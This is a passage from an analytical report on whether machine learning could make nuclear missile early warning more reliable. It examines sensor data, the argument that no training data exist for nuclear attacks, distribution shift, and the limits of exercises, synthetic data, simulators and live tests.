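None of this could warn of a Russian attack, since nobody can put phones next to Russian silos, and sound reaches distant microphones too late. *Infrasound detection highlights of rockets from and to space* (Pilger and Hupe, 2026) describes sensors that pick up the very low-frequency sound of rockets from hundreds or thousands of kilometers away. But the sound of Florida launches first reached the global network that monitors for nuclear tests an average of 113.5 minutes after liftoff, according to figures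 that Popenhagen and colleagues cite. An ICBM would have landed more than an hour earlier. The network also missed about 27 percent of all known orbital launches.

### Satellite images and simulated launches

Infrared satellites are the most important sensors for early warning, but researchers have much less public data for them. *Point Source Target Detection and Localization in Single Frame Infrared Imagery* (2024) explains that existing public data sets don't suit missile warning because their targets are too large and their backgrounds look wrong. The researchers therefore generated their own images with a simulator from the Air Force Institute of Technology.

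Weather satellites record real rocket launches, and meteorologists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's CIMSS publish the images. Two of their posts show difficulties an automatic detector would face. In *How Small of a Rocket Signature can GOES “see”?*, only a glimpse of a small rocket's launch appeared in one heavily enhanced channel of the satellite's camera, though the launch was clearer in an image that combined several channels. In *Satellite signatures of the Roman Space Telescope launch*, a Falcon Heavy rocket produced one hot signature at launch and another six minutes later, when boosters fired their engines to fly back. A program that didn't account for returning boosters might count two launches. In both cases people found the signatures by looking at the images, so these posts are examples of possible data, not tests of a detector.

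A harder task is to tell what kind of rocket has been launched while its engines are still burning. In the master's thesis *Launch Operations for Direct Ascent Trajectory and Re-entry vehicles*, López García (2026) attempts this for ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and rockets bound for orbit. López García builds a catalog of simulated flights by varying the vehicles' properties and steering. The classifier finds the flights in the catalog that are most similar to a new one and chooses the label that most of them have. López García then adds simulated measurement errors to test how well this works with imperfect sensors.

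The thesis checks its simulation model against known examples of each type of vehicle. But the same equations generate both the catalog and all the flights that the classifier sorts, so the test can't reveal whether real missiles steer in ways those equations leave out.

### No published test against trained crews

Nobody has published a test in which software and trained warning crews judged the same tracks, so there is no direct public evidence on whether machine learning or crews detect missiles more reliably.

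The closest thing to a test of software against human analysts is an experiment with six Space Force satellite operators. In *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization*, Ray, Conlon and colleagues (2024) built a dashboard that includes a classifier, a filter for false data and a tool for comparing a track with past ones. The operators used it on simulated infrared data that arrived in real time. Operators and software together classified the data more accurately than the software alone. This suggests that the operators improved accuracy, but it can't show whether the software would be more accurate than a crew working without it.

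If the filter study's labels came from crews, it couldn't have answered the question either. Any disagreement between the filter and the crew would count as the filter's mistake, so the filter could at best match the crew. To show that software is better, an evaluator needs another source to identify each track, such as the country that launched the rocket.

The Space Force may have run such a comparison in secret, since it has the logs, the crews and the filter. But Stengel said that the filter was "all about assisting" operators, and that aim doesn't particularly require testing whether the filter could outperform them.

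### From filtering tracks to assessing an attack

The filter study is good evidence that machine learning can remove a large share of false infrared tracks. But the five best-known alarms suggest that removing them often wouldn't prevent the kind of false alarm that reaches a president.

An infrared track filter should reject sunlight reflected off clouds, which caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983, so a good one might have spared Petrov the decision. A similar filter for radar might have rejected the echoes from the moon in 1960. But in 1979 and 1980 the false missiles entered the system after the sensors, so a filter examining satellite tracks would never have received them. In 1995 even a perfect filter would have passed the Norwegian rocket, because it was a real rocket.

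Claims about machine learning's ability to assess an attack are therefore inferred from its success at a different task. The filter classifies tracks by speed, altitude and similar features, while an officer assessing an attack has to consider all the tracks together, data from other sensors, and why anyone would attack that day.

Some researchers do try to predict intent with software. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) estimates an aircraft's type and intent from its movements and its radar signature, which the researchers computed instead of measuring. They note that there is no common public data set for recognizing military intentions, so each study uses its own and the results are hard to compare. Their cases are one-on-one air combat, in which a pilot who intends to attack has to maneuver differently from one who intends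 to leave, whereas a ballistic missile's path gives no such clue.

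## The argument from missing attack data

The gap between filtering tracks and assessing an attack is also the starting point of the main argument against machine learning in strategic warning. In the January 2025 debate with Sarah Mineiro, Paul Scharre asked, "what is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" Thankfully, he said, there isn't one. In CSIS's transcript, his argument goes roughly like this:

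1. A learning system needs examples of the situations it will face.
2. Nobody has examples of a nuclear attack.
3. In a situation unlike its examples, a learning system is "effectively blind" and can't adapt.
4. People can adapt.

Scharre concludes that AI would fail badly in a nuclear crisis, however well it had worked until then. A good peacetime record could even do harm by persuading crews to trust the software. Alice Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, imagines such a failure during a war over Taiwan in 2029. In her scenario, an American system that has correctly detected every test launch falsely reports a barrage of Chinese submarine missiles.

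Scharre accepts that software can become better than people at a dangerous task, and thinks self-driving cars may already have done so. But developers improved the cars by testing them on the same roads they would later use, and some of the cars killed people in the process. Nobody can test warning software in real nuclear wars. Scharre is not worried about autopilots that land aircraft, because a landing is much the same in war as in peace and engineers can test it beforehand.

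The autopilot exception suggests examining the argument by checking whether each part of a warning crew's job stays the same when a war starts. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer 2025), published by the think tank Chatham House, gives reasons to think that some parts don't. Messmer sees the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle. Developers could try to fill the gap with data from other kinds of crisis, but a system trained on those would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Each nuclear crisis also depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved. Messmer still thinks that AI in early warning could reduce the danger by giving leaders more time.

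Mineiro agreed in the debate that the data are limited. She wanted to use AI to recognize patterns, classify objects and work out flight paths, and to leave the judgment to people. So the dispute is mostly about whether Scharre's argument applies to those narrower tasks.

### How a change in the data misleads a program

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data it meets in use. War could cause it in three ways:

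- The mix of cases could change, which would make the program's probabilities wrong. It would still rank the tracks in the right order, and engineers could correct its scores with Bayes' rule if they knew the new mix.
- The readings could change. A new type of missile, hundreds of plumes at once or a damaged sensor could all produce readings unlike any in the training data.
- The meaning of the readings could change. No submarine has ever attacked anyone with a long-range ballistic missile. On the first day of a nuclear war, readings identical to those from past launches would mean an attack.

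Unfamiliar readings are dangerous because a classifier gives a score to any input. Suppose a program has learned that wildfires stay in place and missiles accelerate, and separates the two groups with a boundary. A track unlike either group still falls on one side of the boundary, and if it falls far from it, the program can report a score of 0.99 even though it has never processed a similar case.

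A change of meaning is worse, because it can't be detected from the readings. Suppose developers collected every strategic missile launch on record and labeled each one "attack" or "not an attack." Every label would be "not an attack." A program that always gave that answer would get a perfect score in training and testing, and then miss the first real attack. Adding another thousand launches would not help, because they would all have the same label.

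The three questions about a track are therefore not equally exposed to the argument:

| Question | What stays the same in war | What may change | Examples of both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a missile or rocket? | Burning fuel is hot and rockets accelerate | Number of plumes, condition of the sensors | Thousands |
| Is it coming here? | Gravity | Steering in flight, condition of the sensors | From regional wars only |
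| Is it a deliberate attack? | Very little | Motives, orders, the political situation | From regional wars only |

An ICBM burns the same fuel in a war as in a test, so distribution shift has little effect on recognizing its plume. A comparison with landing an aircraft fits this part of the job but hardly fits judging intent.

Researchers who try to detect secret nuclear weapons programs have a similar problem. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a meeting organized for the US Energy Department. Participants found that a very large data set can still be "sparse" if the events that matter are rare. A missile warning archive is sparse in this sense, because it may hold many tracks but no strategic attacks.

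### The data that exist

Scharre's second premise is true of nuclear war but not of missile attacks in general. Warning crews have watched several large attacks since 2024. Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026) describes the war that began on February 28, 2026, as "a rare set of data" on long-range strikes.

Several sources give public counts. The Space Force article *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) covers Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* covers the start of the 2026 war but notes that the public data are incomplete. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) draws on a database of Russian air strikes on civilian targets in Ukraine.

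| Kind of data | Public numbers |
|---|---|
| Test shots and space launches | 210 Soviet ICBM tests in 1966 and 1967; 243 Florida space launches in the smartphone study |
| False tracks and other heat sources | More than 100,000 real and false tracks in the Space Force's filter study; "tens of thousands" of infrared events in two years (Grim) |
| Iranian attacks on Israel, 2024 | More than 150 missiles in April, nearly 200 in October (Ayre) |
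| War with Iran, 2026 | More than 500 ballistic missiles by the fourth day (CSIS); 650 medium-range missiles at Israel in about ten weeks, and at least 1,372 missile attacks on Gulf states in the first month (Breaking Defense) |
| War in Ukraine, 2026 | An average of 78 ballistic missiles a month, with 123 in July (Welsch) |

These counts overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. They are still large enough to train and test a program that recognizes missiles, if the sensor recordings survive and developers can get them.

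The counts also overstate how closely the data resemble a mass attack. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates detected 137 ballistic missiles on the first day of the 2026 war, but that count covers a whole day, while a strategic attack lasts half an hour. After the first two days, Iran stopped launching large numbers at once. The raids of 2024 and 2025, which put dozens of missiles in the air together, may therefore be more useful for training than the 2026 data, despite their larger totals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* quotes Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, who commanded the Space Force's operational units, as saying that crews must now be prepared to track many missiles fired simultaneously.

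Regional wars, unlike tests, supply launches that really were attacks. A developer could train a program on these and on harmless launches. But a missile that left Iran for Israel in March 2026 was obviously an attack, because the two countries were at war. A program could get nearly every such case right by learning the places and dates of the fighting, without learning how to recognize the first missile of a new war.

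### The data that do not exist

Some conditions of a nuclear war have no recorded examples, or hardly any:

- Nobody has launched hundreds of ICBMs within a few minutes.
- No current American warning satellite has observed a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, because China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980. Such explosions could blind radars and flood infrared sensors with heat and light.
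- An enemy may have missiles that nobody has seen fly.
- Sensors may be damaged, or may disappear one after another.
- An attacker may want the warning system to reach the wrong conclusion.

Three weeks into the 2026 war, Iran fired two missiles of an unfamiliar type at Diego Garcia, an island with a British and American base 3,800 kilometers away. Iranian officials had said for years that they limited their missiles' range to 2,000 kilometers. Neither missile reached the island. According to Breaking Defense, the missiles were most likely modified satellite launchers.

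Software that only looked for burning rockets should have detected these two easily. Software that identified the type of rocket and inferred its purpose might have labeled an attack on a military base as a harmless space launch, because rockets of that type had previously carried satellites.

Even a familiar missile's flight path can change. Russia altered the paths of its Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles to make them harder for Ukraine's Patriot batteries to hit, and Welsch reports that it has since made their final approach much steeper. A program trained on the earlier paths would have been out of date within the same war. Such changes matter a good deal for interception but much less for detecting a launch, which happens at the start of the flight.

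### Radars lost in the Iran war

Developers can no longer treat sensor damage as a hypothetical problem. On the first day of the 2026 Iran war, Iran hit an AN/FPS-132 in Qatar, a large American-built early warning radar of the same model that the United States uses for strategic warning. Satellite images show damage to at least one of its three arrays, the flat faces that each cover part of the sky, according to The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* (2026). ABC News (2026) found from satellite images that Iran and its allies had targeted radars in at least seven countries and damaged several of the smaller radars that guide missile defenses. In August, General Stephen Whiting confirmed that key radars had been hit, according to Novelly's *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* (2026).

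The military analyst Ron Ben-Yishai told Ynetnews that the damaged radar in Qatar still partly worked. Its reduced performance shortened the warning of launches toward Israel and Jordan, but radars on ships in the Gulf made up for this. Even so, the mix of sensors behind each warning had changed overnight.

A program that combines infrared and radar data could misinterpret such a change. If a working radar that detects 99 percent of missiles reports nothing when a missile should be in view, the odds that the missile is real fall by a factor of about 100. But if the array facing that way has been destroyed, the lack of a detection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds should not change. A program with no information about the damage would underestimate the odds by a factor of about 100, which could lead it to miss an attack.

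Developers can address this by giving the program each sensor's status. They can also delete one radar's data from old recordings and check that the program's output is still sensible. The complete loss of a sensor is therefore one of the easier gaps to fill. Partial damage is harder, because an array that has lost some parts may keep sending readings that look normal but are slightly wrong. The radar in Qatar may have produced some real data of this kind, which would be worth keeping.

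### Whether people have had more practice

One reply to Scharre is that no crew has seen a strategic attack either, so the missing data would count equally against people and software unless people do cope better with new situations.

The best recent evidence comes from Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024. The April attack was larger than anything the crews had dealt with, and by their own account they handled it well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* reports that crews then used the April data to build new training scenarios. Officers had found that the normal scripts took too long during a barrage, so they wrote a shorter report format with only the critical information. They also removed bottlenecks in the data flow and got software updates that displayed the data better. During the October attack, the satellite crew led by Captain Olivia Lane cut its processing time by more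 than 38 percent, according to Ayre.

Part of this supports Scharre. The crews coped the first time they faced an attack on that scale, then worked out for themselves which steps had been slow and changed them within six months. A track classifier can't revise the procedures it is used in, for example by shortening a report form.

But the improvement in October also came from examples. One officer said that after so much practice the second attack was "almost rote," which is roughly the opposite of adapting to something new. The account relies on statements from the crews and their commanders, and it gives no rate of misses or false alarms for either night.

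Crews have only exercises to prepare them for a strategic attack. If exercises can prepare people for something they have never seen, supporters of software can fairly ask why simulated data couldn't prepare a program. Scharre would presumably answer that people also bring a general understanding of the world. Petrov had never seen an American attack, but he had a view of what one would look like and knew that new equipment often breaks.

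Scharre's 2003 example is less helpful to this case. The operators nominally in control of highly automated Patriot missile batteries allowed them to shoot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre blames the automation for being too complex to understand, but the operators still didn't adapt to a new situation in time. The reply therefore removes the presumption that crews are reliable in a real attack, but it doesn't show that software is any better, since neither has a record of detecting real attacks.

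### What physics can supply

Supporters can also point out that some software needs no examples of an attack. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity largely determines where it will land. In the simplest case, a missile launched at 45 degrees over flat ground with no air resistance, the formula is

distance = speed² ÷ *g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared. A missile that reaches 2 kilometers per second lands about 408 kilometers away. If the sensors misjudge its speed by 1 percent, the prediction is off by about 2 percent, or 8 kilometers. Over intercontinental distances, the program has to account for the curve of the Earth, and errors in speed matter more. But the calculation is the same for a test and for an attack, and it would have worked on the missiles fired at Diego Garcia whatever they had carried before.

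This reply is strong when the task is to predict where a missile is going, but weaker for weapons that steer. Breaking Defense notes that many Iranian medium-range missiles now have warheads that maneuver during the last part of their flight, which makes the exact impact point harder to predict. A physical model can still give the area such a warhead could reach, but not the reason for the launch.

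Laws of physics also differ from the ordinary hand-written rules in older software, which cope badly with situations their designers did not foresee. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019), a master's thesis by a US Navy officer, therefore recommends using learning systems to identify false alarms in sensor data. Falcone sees learning as a way to deal with surprises, but Scharre thinks it fails when they occur.

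Both views can be right. A learning system can handle a cloud reflection its designers never listed, as long as it resembles others in the training data, but it may fail on something that resembles none of them. The formula for a falling object works whether or not the case resembles earlier examples.

Borders and colleagues report that combining learning with expert knowledge of this kind made several otherwise intractable problems solvable. They warn that models without such knowledge will suffer "spectacular failures in the wild." For missile warning, the natural combination is to use a classifier to identify whether a hot spot is a rocket, then use physics to calculate where the rocket is going. The classifier would then be used for the task that has thousands of examples.

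### Software that reports what it does not recognize

A program can report "unknown" when a track is unfamiliar, which would be safer than giving a confident score without relevant training data. Developers can measure how far each new track is from the nearest training examples and make the program report "unknown" beyond a certain distance. They can also train several models separately and treat strong disagreement among them as a sign that the case is unfamiliar.

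Somebody has to set the limit, however, and the choice involves the same kind of trade-off as any threshold. If the program marked only 1 percent of ordinary tracks as unknown, it would still produce about 65 such reports in a month with 6,500 potential events. A limit that marked fewer tracks as unknown would let more strange cases through with a normal score.

A mass attack is likely to look unfamiliar, so the program might report "unknown" for many tracks when the crew most needed its help. The crew would then have to classify those tracks themselves, with little time left. An "unknown" is still much better than a wrong answer, but on those tracks, detection would be no more reliable than the crew. Discarding tracks marked "unknown" would be far worse than leaving them to the crew, because it could remove the attack from the screen.

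More fundamentally, these methods detect only unusual readings, so they would miss an attack that looked like a test. A single submarine missile rising from the Barents Sea could match a hundred recorded tests in every measurement. The program would correctly classify the missile as familiar but would have no way to determine that this launch was the start of a war. The reply therefore works reasonably well for new missiles and damaged sensors but doesn't work for identifying intent.

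### Solving new problems in 2026

Scharre's claim that AI can't adapt to novelty was already very broad in January 2025, and it is no longer true as stated. In 2026, general-purpose models solved famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had found the solutions before, so the models' training data could not have contained them.

This also changes the argument about context. Scharre said that an AI in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was trained to do. That is true of a track classifier, but a current general-purpose model could consider the small number of missiles and the newness of the satellites if someone gave it that information. Petrov's story would be a poor test of this because the models' training text contains many accounts of it. A model could repeat the right answer without reasoning through the problem.

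But a new problem in mathematics comes with a complete and exact statement, while a warning crew has partial data that may be corrupt, and often has to work out which instruments to trust. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can also verify a proposed proof before anyone relies on it, so a model can fail many times and still succeed. During an alarm there is time for perhaps one answer, and nobody can confirm it before the warheads would land.

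Reliability also depends on how often a system is wrong across all the cases it meets. A list of solved problems doesn't give that rate, because it omits failed attempts. A model that solved one famous mathematical problem in a hundred attempts would be remarkable, but the same error rate would make a missile warning system useless.

So the progress of 2026 refutes the general premise that learning systems cannot recognize anything outside their training data. It is a good reason to test general-purpose models on attack assessment instead of ruling them out. But it does not show how often they would be wrong in such a test, and it is very little evidence about small classifiers that process infrared tracks, which are a different kind of program.

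### An attacker who chooses the case

Scharre also warned that opponents would try to fool AI systems or tamper with their training data. Deliberate deception differs from the other gaps because an enemy might design an attack to exploit a program's weaknesses, while unfamiliar patterns of sunlight and clouds occur by chance.

A low average error rate on past launches gives no protection against an attacker who knows which kind of case the program misjudges and can produce it. Suppose a program misjudges one of 10,000 kinds of case and handles all the others correctly. If cases arrive at random and each kind is equally common, its error rate is 0.01 percent. If an attacker deliberately produces the kind it misjudges, the error rate for that attack is 100 percent.

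Human analysts can also be deceived, and surprise attacks have succeeded against them many times. Software has the added weakness that every copy of a program makes the same mistakes, so an opponent who obtained a copy could find those mistakes in advance. An opponent can't study human crews this way, because crews vary and can't be copied.

Physics limits what deception can achieve in the early stages of warning. Hiding the heat of several hundred large rockets would be extremely difficult, but a false announcement might be enough to hide the purpose of a single launch. Using several kinds of sensor makes deception harder, as long as the attacker can't mislead them all through one shared weakness. But a test on recorded launches can't show how well a program resists deception unless some of the launching countries were trying to deceive it.

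## What exercises and simulations can show

Militaries can't stage a nuclear attack to test a warning system, so they use substitutes. They show simulated attacks to crews, generate artificial data for software, connect simulators to the real computers, and launch unarmed missiles. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It wants simulation to fill the gap, as long as testers keep comparing its predictions with physical tests.

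| Substitute | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack shown to a crew | Screens, procedures, workload | Surprise, doubt, consequences | Crews can carry out the procedures in time |
| Synthetic data for a model | Any attack its authors can describe | Whatever they got wrong or didn't think of | The program handles the attacks they described |
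| Simulator connected to real hardware | Message traffic, timing, large raids | Sensor errors and missiles that nobody has modeled | The system keeps up and its parts agree |
| Live test launch | A real missile and real sensors | Large numbers, most enemy missiles, hostile intent | The system detects this kind of missile |

None of the four is a good test of attack assessment. In a simulation, the scriptwriter decides whether an attack is deliberate, so a correct answer from a crew or program shows only that it agreed with the scriptwriter.

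### Why crews behave differently in exercises

An exercise puts a crew at its consoles with a realistic number of tracks and very little time. Organizers know the correct answers and can repeat the same simulated attack with many crews, so they can measure how long each step takes and which steps crews skip. They can't easily measure how readily a crew would believe a real attack, because crews expect an attack during an exercise.

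*Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 article in War on the Rocks, makes this criticism of American training. It was written by Frank Nuño, a naval officer who served several aviation tours in nuclear command and control, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on detecting nuclear explosions from space. They explained that planners script nuclear war exercises months ahead and that participants adjust their schedules to take part. Usually, tension rises in the script, commanders raise the alert level, extra staff join the crews, and then the missiles come.

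Bayes' rule shows how much this expectation matters. Suppose half of all exercise sessions contain an attack and, as in the earlier illustration, an infrared alarm is about 173,000 times as likely with an attack as without one. In the exercise, the alarm makes the odds of an attack about 173,000 to 1. On an ordinary night, the same alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being real. A crew that immediately believes the alarm in the exercise is reasoning correctly, but its reaction doesn't show what it would believe on an ordinary night.

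In the mammogram experiment described earlier, radiologists missed two and a half times as many cancers during normal work as in a session where cancer was common. If warning crews respond the same way, the miss rate measured in an exercise could be less than half their true miss rate.

Exercise messages also carry labels. Under the STRATCOM instruction that Hayes quotes, theater crews begin a simulated launch report with "exercise, exercise, exercise" when required. The label keeps everyone else on the line from mistaking the report for a real one. Operators who hear it also already know the answer to "is this for real?", the question Nuño and Standley expect any operator to ask in a real attack.

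A crew that makes a mistake in an exercise gets a poor grade at worst. Nuño and Standley think that crews come to treat exercises as an obligation of the job and concentrate on meeting training goals. They also report that training habits carry over into reality, and suggest that a crew in a real nuclear emergency might think first about its rest requirements.

They acknowledge that some nuclear command crews practice launches without advance notice, but argue that even these drills are mostly about meeting benchmarks. They want commanders to be free to depart from the script. They also want a "red team," a group that plays the enemy, to combine a surprise strike with cyberattacks and false information.

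Nuño and Standley rely on what they have observed and give no figures for how crews perform, but their historical example is a good one. On the morning of December 7, 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii picked up at least 50 aircraft 137 miles away. They checked their equipment for faults, found none and told headquarters, which replied that the planes were friendly bombers. The operators had correctly detected the attack on Pearl Harbor, but headquarters misjudged what they reported.

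Theater crews have had more realistic practice since 2018, including scenarios they built from Iran's 2024 attacks. That practice addresses the criticism about scale better than the criticism about surprise. Crews at Buckley had advance notice of Iran's 2025 salvo against al-Udeid, so even that real attack didn't show how they would react to an unexpected one.

A track classifier gives the same data the same score whether or not anyone calls it an exercise, but a crew may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. (A general-purpose model that reads messages might respond to the word "exercise" much as a person would.) An exercise that pits a classifier against a crew therefore compares the program's normal behavior with the crew's exercise behavior, and a crew that wins narrowly might still do worse than the classifier on an ordinary night.

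### Synthetic data and circular tests

Synthetic data are artificial sensor readings that a simulator generates from assumptions about missiles, sensors and backgrounds. They let developers create raids that nobody has ever seen, in any quantity and with perfectly accurate labels. This is a good way to find serious faults, such as a program losing half the missiles in a simulated raid of 300.

A high score is harder to interpret. If the same simulator generates both the training and test data, the program can score well by learning the simulator's assumptions. Keeping the two sets separate doesn't solve this, because both contain the same assumptions.

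Suppose the designers of a simulator believe that nobody would start a nuclear war with a small strike. Their simulated attacks contain 50 to 300 missiles, and their harmless events contain 1 to 10. A program can separate the two perfectly by learning a cutoff of, say, 30 missiles. Tested on 1,000 new attacks from the same simulator, it detects every one.

Then another team builds a simulator in which some attacks open with only a few missiles, perhaps to blind the radars. The program misses all of these. Suppose that crews with the same false-alarm rate miss 2 percent of the large attacks and 30 percent of the small ones. If *s* is the share of attacks that open small, the miss rates are:

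program: *s*

crew: 0.02 × (1 − *s*) + 0.30 × *s* = 0.02 + 0.28*s*

The two rates are equal when *s* = 0.02 ÷ 0.72, or about 2.8 percent.

| Share of attacks that open small | Program misses | Crew misses | Better at detecting attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% | Program |
| 1% | 1% | 2.3% | Program |
| 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | Equal |
| 5% | 5% | 3.4% | Crew |
| 20% | 20% | 7.6% | Crew |

The program outperforms the crew only if fewer than about 1 in 36 attacks begin with only a handful of missiles. Nobody knows the true share, and officers in 1983 and 1995 made opposite assumptions about whether a war could begin that way.

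### Partial remedies

An independent simulator, like the one in the example, can expose a hidden assumption, but only if the teams that build the two simulators work from different assumptions. Tests, like sensors, can have common-cause failures. If both teams take their description of a Russian missile from the same intelligence estimate, an error in the estimate will affect both simulators and make their agreement misleading.

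The Pentagon's formal version of this check is accreditation, an official judgment that a model is good enough for a particular use, and the process has been slow. In its review of fiscal year 2016, DOT&E said it had reported every year since 2010 that it could make only limited use of results from unaccredited missile defense models. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers fiscal year 2025, finds that independent accreditation has sped up but significant gaps remain.

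Developers can also compare simulated launches with recorded ones. Defense Daily reported that the U.S. Missile Defense Agency reconstructed a real flight test in a ground test to help validate its simulators. A developer of warning software could also train a second classifier to tell simulated tracks from recorded ones. If the classifier succeeds, the simulator is getting something wrong, and the features the classifier relies on can help the developer find the error.

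Testers can compare simulated missile launches with recordings of real ones to check brightness, acceleration and sensor noise, which can be measured in any launch. They can't check how many missiles an enemy would fire first, because there is no recorded nuclear missile attack to compare with.

Testers can vary the number in assumptions like that and see when the verdict changes, as in the table. For missile defense, DOT&E similarly recommends simulated threats with adjustable properties so that testers can explore the variations "quickly and methodically." This method shows which assumptions matter, but only among those the testers have noticed. If the program beat the crew at every plausible value of *s*, for example, nobody would need to know the true value.

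When a few real events exist, developers can hold back a whole event for testing. Borders and colleagues describe a project at Los Alamos National Laboratory that estimated a reactor's power level from sensors placed around it. Only five events in the data involved partial power, and the readings within each event were closely related, so the researchers trained their model on four events and tested it on the fifth. A missile warning team could train a model on data from one regional war and test it on data from another, which would be a much harder test than randomly splitting the tracks from both.

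### How well simulated events have predicted real ones

A recent study of nuclear reactors shows which error rates developers can measure without real attacks. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect hackers who replace a reactor's true sensor signals with old recordings. They trained neural networks only on normal data from Purdue University's research reactor. The networks predicted the next values of eight signals, and a large gap between prediction and reading indicated a possible attack.

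The researchers then tested the system on attacks they had constructed. It detected the false data with more than 93 percent accuracy and less than 1 percent false positives. The false-positive figure is more trustworthy because normal operation supplies plenty of real data for measuring false alarms, while the detection figure depends on how closely the constructed attacks resemble what a hacker would do. Dahm and colleagues likewise say that, across their field, it is impossible to validate these methods, "especially the false negative rates" (the misses), without real-world data.

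Missile warning has the same imbalance, because developers have years of real data from peacetime and regional wars for measuring false alarms, but only simulated strategic attacks for measuring misses.

Experience with other weapons suggests caution about simulated attacks. The US Navy tests ships' defenses against incoming missiles on a remotely controlled ship, because most of these tests would be too dangerous with people aboard. DOT&E (2015) found that simulations, though useful, had "not been able to reproduce the results of many of these tests." Those engineers had the actual ship and could fire missiles at it, whereas a simulator of a Russian first strike has to represent another country's weapons and plans without any live result to correct it. Simulators have presumably improved since then, but testers would have to demonstrate the improvement for each use.

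Borders and colleagues raise a related concern about detecting secret nuclear weapons programs. Researchers often study such activity in controlled settings, and the patterns they find may not hold for the many ways a country could build a weapon.

### Simulators connected to the real hardware

Testers can also feed simulated sensor signals into the real computers, software and communication lines, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. The Missile Defense Agency does this regularly. In one test, it simulated theater, regional and strategic attacks at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Runs Hardware In Ground Test*. Missile defense shares satellites and large radars with missile warning, so its tests are a fair guide to how warning systems could be tested.

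Simulated attacks are best at finding faults in how machines work together. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), head of Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), told Congress that computers at NORAD and three other command centers processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognized the problem in 1980, and about half of the differences remained five years later. Sending one simulated attack to all four centers would reveal such differences, even if the attack were unrealistic.

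The Air Force used simulated satellite data to test new SBIRS ground software in 2016 and 2019. The 2016 test also included real events and recordings, while the old ground system kept running, according to DOT&E's *SBIRS HIGH*. Early results in 2019 showed that the software performed well but fell short of some requirements. DOT&E's *SBIRS* adds that the Air Force could not emulate some emerging threats to SBIRS, which made it harder to judge how the system would perform against them.

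Missile defense testers still had this problem in 2025. DOT&E has warned since fiscal year 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than the Pentagon develops models of them. The Missile Defense Agency's real-time test equipment has also sometimes been unable to handle the more complex models. In fiscal year 2024 the agency stopped funding an all-digital simulation of the whole system. DOT&E says that without one, nobody can fully assess how well the system works.

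In April and May 2025, the Space Force used modeling and simulation to test the early warning radar at Clear, Alaska, after an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification. DOT&E doesn't give the results or say whether the upgrade uses machine learning. The test shows that the military is willing to use simulation to evaluate classification software for a strategic warning radar, which makes the quality of the simulators more important.

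### Live test launches

A test launch shows what sensor readings look like with a real missile, real weather and real noise. In February and May 2025, the Missile Defense Agency collected data from two Air Force test launches of Minuteman ICBMs. In June, the Long Range Discrimination Radar tracked a target that resembled an ICBM and sent the data to the missile defense system, which then simulated an interception. Launches like these can show that a system detects and tracks a particular kind of missile.

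Live flight tests can't show how a detection system would handle hundreds of missiles. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) notes that range safety, security, cost and logistics all limit live testing. It also criticizes the Missile Defense Agency for often designing flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to be realistic. A series of successful tests may therefore provide little evidence of how the system would perform under conditions that the organizers didn't choose.

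American launches are also a weak test of a crew's judgment. STRATCOM's instruction puts planned US and Canadian launches in a separate category of "domestic" missile events, and crews normally know about them beforehand. An unannounced foreign launch is a better test because the crew has to work out where the missile is going.

Real wars can reveal what planned tests left out. In fiscal year 2025, which included the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, the Missile Defense Agency analyzed how its systems had performed in real events. DOT&E says the analysis identified features the agency should add to its test program.

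### Keeping simulated attacks out of the live system

Realistic exercises produce data that look like an attack, and those data are dangerous if they reach people who might act on them. This happened in November 1979. NORAD responded by building a separate test facility in Colorado Springs for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Its computers did the same job as those in NORAD's underground command post, so engineers could develop and stress-test software away from the live system.

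After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD began checking its communication lines with ordinary test messages instead of blank attack warnings. It also added a display so its own staff could see what it was sending to the other command posts. GAO expected these changes to prevent the same false alarms from recurring. Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the causes of the earlier failures but that "false events have not stopped."

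A test on a separate copy of the live system shows only how the copy behaves. If engineers update the live system but not the test facility, or connect the two to different equipment, a good test result may no longer apply, so somebody has to keep checking that the two match.

Another risk of machine learning is that simulated attacks will get into the training data. Developers trained the Space Force's track filter on logs from the operational system. If such logs contained exercise data, the simulated raids might be labeled "false" because no missiles flew. A program could then learn to treat hundreds of missiles rising at once as a false alarm.

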